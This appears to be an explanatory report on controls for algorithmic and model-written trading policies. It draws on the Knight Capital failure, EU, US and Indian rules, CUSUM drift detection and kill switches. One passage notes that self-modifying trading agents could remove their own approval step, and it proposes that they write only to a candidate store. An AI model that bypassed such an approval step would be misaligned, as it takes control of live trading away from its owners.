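Power Peg turned the 212 customer orders it received into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Knight lost over $460 million on the resulting positions, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

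### Which checks would have caught the fault

| Check | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|
| Reading the new code | No. The new code worked on every server that had it |
| Proving properties of the new code | No. The eighth server was running a different program |
| Retesting Power Peg in 2005 | Yes. A test would have shown that it no longer stopped |
| A second person checking all eight servers | Yes, days before trading began |
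| Treating the 97 emails as alarms | Yes, up to 89 minutes before the market opened |
| Knight's limit on order prices | No. It didn't cover orders received before the opening auction |
| Comparing shares traded with shares ordered | Yes, on the first order that Power Peg overfilled |
| An automatic limit on total positions | Not the cause, but it would have kept the loss small |
| A person watching the positions | No. Senior staff saw them growing at the open, and trading continued |
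| A kill function | Not the cause, but quick use would have cut the loss |

A code reviewer could have found the danger only by checking what else on the servers responded to the flag. A reviewer or an author model that receives only the new file can't check this.

Comparing shares traded with shares ordered is the most useful check in the table, because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the cause of the error. It would have worked just as well against a bug in the new code or a duplicated message. The SEC noted that another part of Knight's system had detected that the parent orders were filled, but that this information wasn't passed on to SMARS.

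The $2 million limit would also have worked if Knight had connected it to SMARS. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so the account would have reached its limit in under a second. Instead, staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

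### What the European rules require

The main European text is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which traders and lawyers usually call RTS 6. Its requirements apply to investment firms and cover a trading algorithm from its first test to its yearly review.

1. **Testing.** The firm tests the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must show that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working in stressed markets, and that the firm can switch it off there if necessary. The firm also tests that the algorithm communicates properly with each exchange.
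2. **Controlled deployment.** A person chosen by senior management authorises the release. Beforehand, the firm sets limits on how many instruments the algorithm may trade, on the price, value and number of its orders, on its positions and on the number of exchanges it uses.
3. **Material changes.** A designated person reviews each material change before it goes live, in more depth if the change is bigger. The firm records when the change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it.
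4. **Pre-trade limits.** The firm's systems block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes, and cap the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, the system disables the strategy until a designated person turns it back on.
5. **Real-time monitoring.** Both the trader and an independent risk function watch the algorithm during trading. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.
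6. **Kill function.** The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. For this it has to know which algorithm sent each order.
7. **Annual validation.** The risk function reviews every algorithm and writes a report, internal audit checks it, and senior management approves it. The firm also tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months.

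Knight made, on average, about 7,400 trades and took on $12 million of new positions every five seconds. An alert therefore can't replace the automatic limits, which act before an order leaves the firm. The rule on repeated executions would probably have stopped Power Peg if Knight had set a sensible threshold.

### The American and Indian rules

The American rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), is much shorter. It leaves testing and deployment to the broker and concentrates on the point where orders enter the market. A broker must reject any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders with the wrong price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

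The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year by August 2012. Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm, mostly by listing existing controls and confirming that they worked, and concluded that it met the rule. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the regulator had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

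India's framework also covers individuals who trade with their own programs. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), requires every algorithmic order to carry an identifier issued by the exchange. The exchange can then stop all orders from one algorithm without blocking the broker's other customers. Brokers need the exchange's approval for each algorithm they offer and for any change to it.

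SEBI divides algorithms into white-box algorithms, whose logic users can see, understand and replicate, and black-box algorithms, whose logic is hidden from users. The provider of a black-box algorithm has to register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. If the provider changes the logic, it has to register the algorithm again as a new one and write a new report.

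These categories don't fit model-written policies well. An investor who asks a language model for a trading rule receives the full program, which suggests a white box. But SEBI's definition also requires that users can understand the logic, and an investor who can't read Python may not understand it. A language model that chooses each trade live would be closer to a black box, because nobody can reliably replicate its answers.

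Under SEBI's framework, investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only if they send more than a set number of orders per second. A rule that trades once a day would not have to be registered, however much of the owner's savings it controls. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the market, but it leaves the owner to do all the checking. SEBI first planned to start the framework in August 2025 but postponed it after brokers asked for more time. It has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026, under the timetable that SEBI (2025) set in September.

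### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls and that most clearly defined a material change. Most of the weaknesses concerned who was responsible for what. Some firms had out-of-date deployment policies, some inventories didn't name the people allowed to operate an algorithm, and some firms didn't understand how algorithms they had bought were developed. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) confirmed that the regulator required two firms to give formal assurances of improvement.

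*Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage supervisor FINRA, lists firms that set unreasonable capital thresholds or let an exchange choose them. A limit far above what the firm could afford to lose would satisfy the wording of a checklist but would not have protected Knight.

The most detailed recent guidance is the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which isn't binding but tells national supervisors how to apply the 2017 regulation. ESMA asks firms to check the total of the child orders sent for each parent order, so that a looping algorithm can't exceed the original amount. It also distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which are set at a lower level and warn the trader.

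Neither the regulation nor the law behind it mentions AI, but ESMA wants firms to cover their use of AI in the annual validation and to be able to explain how it affects an algorithm's decisions. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, points out that firms may not be able to explain many AI tools this way. A finished program is easier to explain than a model that decides live, which gives trading firms another reason to prefer the program.

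ESMA's discussion of AI mostly concerns models that generate trading signals or keep adapting, but its general rules also cover programs that a model wrote. A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. The owner of a policy should therefore always be able to stop it without relying on the author model or the company that runs that model.

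### Binding approval to the exact version

Knight's eighth server shows why an approval has to identify exactly what will run. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if even one character of the file changes. An approval record for a policy could contain hashes of:

- the program and its fitted numbers
- the software libraries it uses
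- its settings, including any flags
- the specification and the limits in the runtime guard

The deployment system recalculates the hashes before it starts the policy, and does not start it if any hash differs from the record. Every server then reports its hashes at regular intervals. At Knight, these reports would have shown that the eighth server's hashes differed from those of the other seven.

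The hashes have to cover everything the server can run. If Knight had checked the new file only on the servers that had it, the check might have missed the server that didn't, and old code left beside the new file could still have been dangerous. Deleting unused code is safer than relying on a flag to keep it off.

Going back to the previous version also needs approval. Knight's engineers restored software that had run safely a week earlier, which made things worse because the meaning of the flag had changed in the meantime. An owner should test the previous version against current inputs before the release, and keep it ready only if it passes. Otherwise, the plan for handling trouble should be to stop the policy.

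### Releasing in stages

Even the right version can behave differently in a live market, so firms usually start with small trades. The FCA found firms sending small pilot trades and studying each one closely. Many firms also reviewed an established algorithm as if it were new when they took it to a new market.

Suppose an owner allows a new policy to hold at most £10,000 of shares bought with cash. If the guard enforces that limit and the policy doesn't buy more shares after losses, no fault in the policy can lose more than £10,000. A daily loss limit restricts how much the policy can lose in a day through repeated buying.

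A small pilot limits the damage from a fault but may not reveal it. If one order in 500 triggers the fault, a pilot of 200 orders has a 67 per cent chance of missing it. The owner would need about 1,500 orders without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 500, by the 3/*n* rule. The owner can reach that number while raising the limits gradually.

The length of each stage matters as well as the number of orders. A stage should last until the policy has run through the events that matter to it, such as an opening auction, a share split or a day of heavy trading. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but the exchange's new programme, which the flag was for, didn't begin until 1 August, so the missing file couldn't cause trouble during the earlier stages. If an event is too rare to wait for, the owner can replay recorded data from a past one through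 the deployed system without sending the orders.

### Approving every change

The European regulation requires a review only for material changes, so someone must decide which changes are material. ESMA defines a material change broadly, as "any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm. The length of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is material, since a short edit transformed Ahmed and colleagues' Pong controller.

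The simplest rule for a model-written policy is to treat every change as material. Some of the firms the FCA reviewed already required a senior manager to approve all changes. Others searched for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor.

Small changes can also add up. If a model raises a policy's typical order size by 2 per cent every week, orders are 67 per cent larger after half a year. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before could miss this, because no single change looks important. The reviewer should also compare each version with the last one that went through the full set of tests. ESMA warns that small changes can add up in the same way when firms recalibrate their algorithms.

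An author model can produce a new version every night, and a person who has to approve 250 versions a year will probably stop reading them carefully. The owner has two reasonable ways to reduce the work. One is to run the automatic checks on every version but release only one a month. The other is to approve a range, such as any threshold between 0.18 and 0.22, after testing the policy across all of it. The model can then recalibrate within the range, and the guard rejects any value outside it. In both cases, unreleased versions still belong in the trial count.

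Xia and colleagues describe trading agents that change their own strategy code or the procedure for updating it. Such an agent could remove the approval step. It should therefore be able to write only to a store of candidate versions, and a separate system that it can't edit should move approved versions to the live server.

### Detecting drift

A policy can also become unsuitable without any change to its code, because the market changes. A common way to detect this is the CUSUM statistic (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It adds up small deviations in one direction until the total is too large to put down to chance. To detect a fall in some daily measurement *x*, the owner calculates

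*C* today = max(0, *C* yesterday + *k* − *x*)

where *k* is halfway between the normal average and the average the owner wants to detect. While the policy works normally, *x* is usually above *k* and *C* keeps returning to zero. After a fall, *C* tends to rise, and it raises an alarm when it passes a chosen level. For an increase, the owner uses *x* − *k* instead.

#### A change in the order rate

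Suppose a trading rule normally sends 20 orders a minute and its owner wants to know if the rate doubles. *k* is then 30, and the owner also sets the alarm level at 30. A fault doubles the rate after the second minute.

| Minute | Orders sent | Orders minus 30 | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | 41 | +11 | 11 |
| 4 | 38 | +8 | 19 |
| 5 | 43 | +13 | 32, alarm |

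The alarm comes three minutes after the fault begins. False alarms would be extremely rare if orders arrived independently, but real orders come in bursts, so the owner should choose the level by running the calculation on past logs.

#### The loss of an edge

Profits are much less informative. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 earns an average of 1/√252 ≈ 0.063 standard deviations a day, since a year has about 252 trading days. If the strategy loses its edge, that average falls to 0, which is a small change compared with the normal daily variation in profits.

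Two approximations show how long CUSUM takes to detect such a change. Let *δ* be the size of the change in standard deviations, and let *h* be *δ* × (alarm level + 1.17), where the 1.17 allows for checking at intervals instead of continuously. Then

average time between false alarms ≈ (2/*δ*²) × (*e*^*h* − *h* − 1)

average delay in detecting the change ≈ (2/*δ*²) × (*h* − 1 + *e*^−*h*)

For this strategy, 2/*δ*² is 504 trading days, or two years. With an alarm level of 32, *h* is about 2.09. A strategy that still works will then cause a false alarm about once every 10 years, and the owner will take 2.4 years on average to notice that the edge has gone. If the owner accepts only one false alarm every 20 years, the average delay rises to 3.4 years. Real returns have more extreme days than these formulas assume, so the true figures are probably worse.

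Measuring every trade gives an answer sooner. Suppose the cost of executing a trade rises by 0.2 standard deviations, perhaps because other traders have begun to anticipate the orders. CUSUM can detect this after about 330 trades on average, with one false alarm in 100,000 trades. For a policy that trades 100 times a day, that is just over three days.

A strategy's owner should monitor order rates, execution costs, position sizes and the guard's interventions, and compare them with the values recorded at approval. But a strategy can stop being profitable while all of these stay normal, and the best protection against that is to give it an expiry date.

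### Setting an expiry date

The European regulation requires a yearly validation, but an algorithm doesn't stop automatically if the firm is late. If the approval record includes an expiry date, the deployment system stops running the policy after that date unless somebody has approved it again.

An approval's expiry date should depend on how quickly the conditions it was based on could change. A year might suit a slow trading rule, while a pricing script facing new competitors might need review after a month. Renewal should include new tests on data from after the last approval, because repeating the old tests on an unchanged program would give the same results.

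A policy may still hold positions when it expires, so stopping it suddenly could be harmful. A safer rule is to stop it from opening new positions a few days before the expiry date, but let it keep closing existing ones until that date. A person then takes over any positions that remain.

### Who can stop the policy, and what happens to its positions

Knight had no procedure for when its engineers should disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to diagnose SMARS while it traded. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading. At that rate, a five-minute search for a manager with the authority to stop SMARS would have cost about $50 million.

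The owner should name at least two people who can stop the policy without asking anyone, and make sure one of them is always available while it runs. The owner should also write down the conditions for stopping in advance as numbers, such as a position above £1 million or an order rate above 100 a minute. Where possible, the system should stop the policy automatically. SEBI expects a kill switch to halt trading by itself when preset conditions are met. A mistaken stop usually means a few missed trades, so nobody should be blamed for one.

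A kill function cancels orders but leaves existing positions open. If Knight had stopped after one minute, it would still have owned or owed well over $100 million of shares, assuming it built up its positions at the average pace. The European Commission therefore requires firms to plan how to manage outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

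Cancelling every order can increase the risk. A policy may have left an order with the exchange to sell its shares if the price falls 5 per cent, and cancelling that order leaves the shares unprotected. Another policy might buy £10 million of shares and then sell £10 million of index futures to protect itself against a general fall in the market. If somebody stops it after it buys the shares but before it sells the futures, a 3 per cent fall would cost about £300,000.

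The owner should decide in advance which orders stay open after the policy is stopped and who takes over its positions. Selling a small position in a heavily traded share immediately is usually fine. Selling a large one all at once may push the price down, so selling it in portions over several hours may lose less. Someone should rehearse the stop, including the handover, on a test account.

### Where machines differ from markets

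These procedures depend on features of trading that other fields lack, most clearly when someone stops a policy. When a trading rule stops, the shares stay in the account and a person can take an hour to decide what to do with them. When a vehicle's controller stops, a vehicle still moving at 20 metres per second covers another 40 metres in two seconds. A hot slab left between rollers cools and may damage them. Switching off a moving machine's controller can therefore be more dangerous than leaving it on, so the machine needs a fallback controller.

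Many trades can also be reversed. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake and buy back those it owed, although doing so cost $460 million. But a slab rolled too thin can't be restored, so a machine's owner has to put more of the effort into proofs, tests and guards that act before the command takes effect.

Staged release is also harder in a steel mill than in trading. A trader can start with an order for a single share, but a mill has to roll a whole slab. The mill's owner can start with cheap steel, thick plate and low speeds, but a controller that works under those conditions may still fail on thin plate at full speed. An owner who copied staged release from trading without noticing this would be too confident in the controller.

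Exchanges and brokers also keep records of a trading firm's orders, and the European Commission requires firms to compare those records with their own logs. In a factory, the only log often comes from the computer that runs the controller. A separate sensor with its own storage can provide an independent record.

Drift is often easier to detect in a machine than in a trading strategy, because the machine's measurements are less noisy than profits. If worn rollers shift a steel controller's final temperature error by one standard deviation, CUSUM can detect the change after about 15 slabs, with one false alarm in 10,000 slabs.
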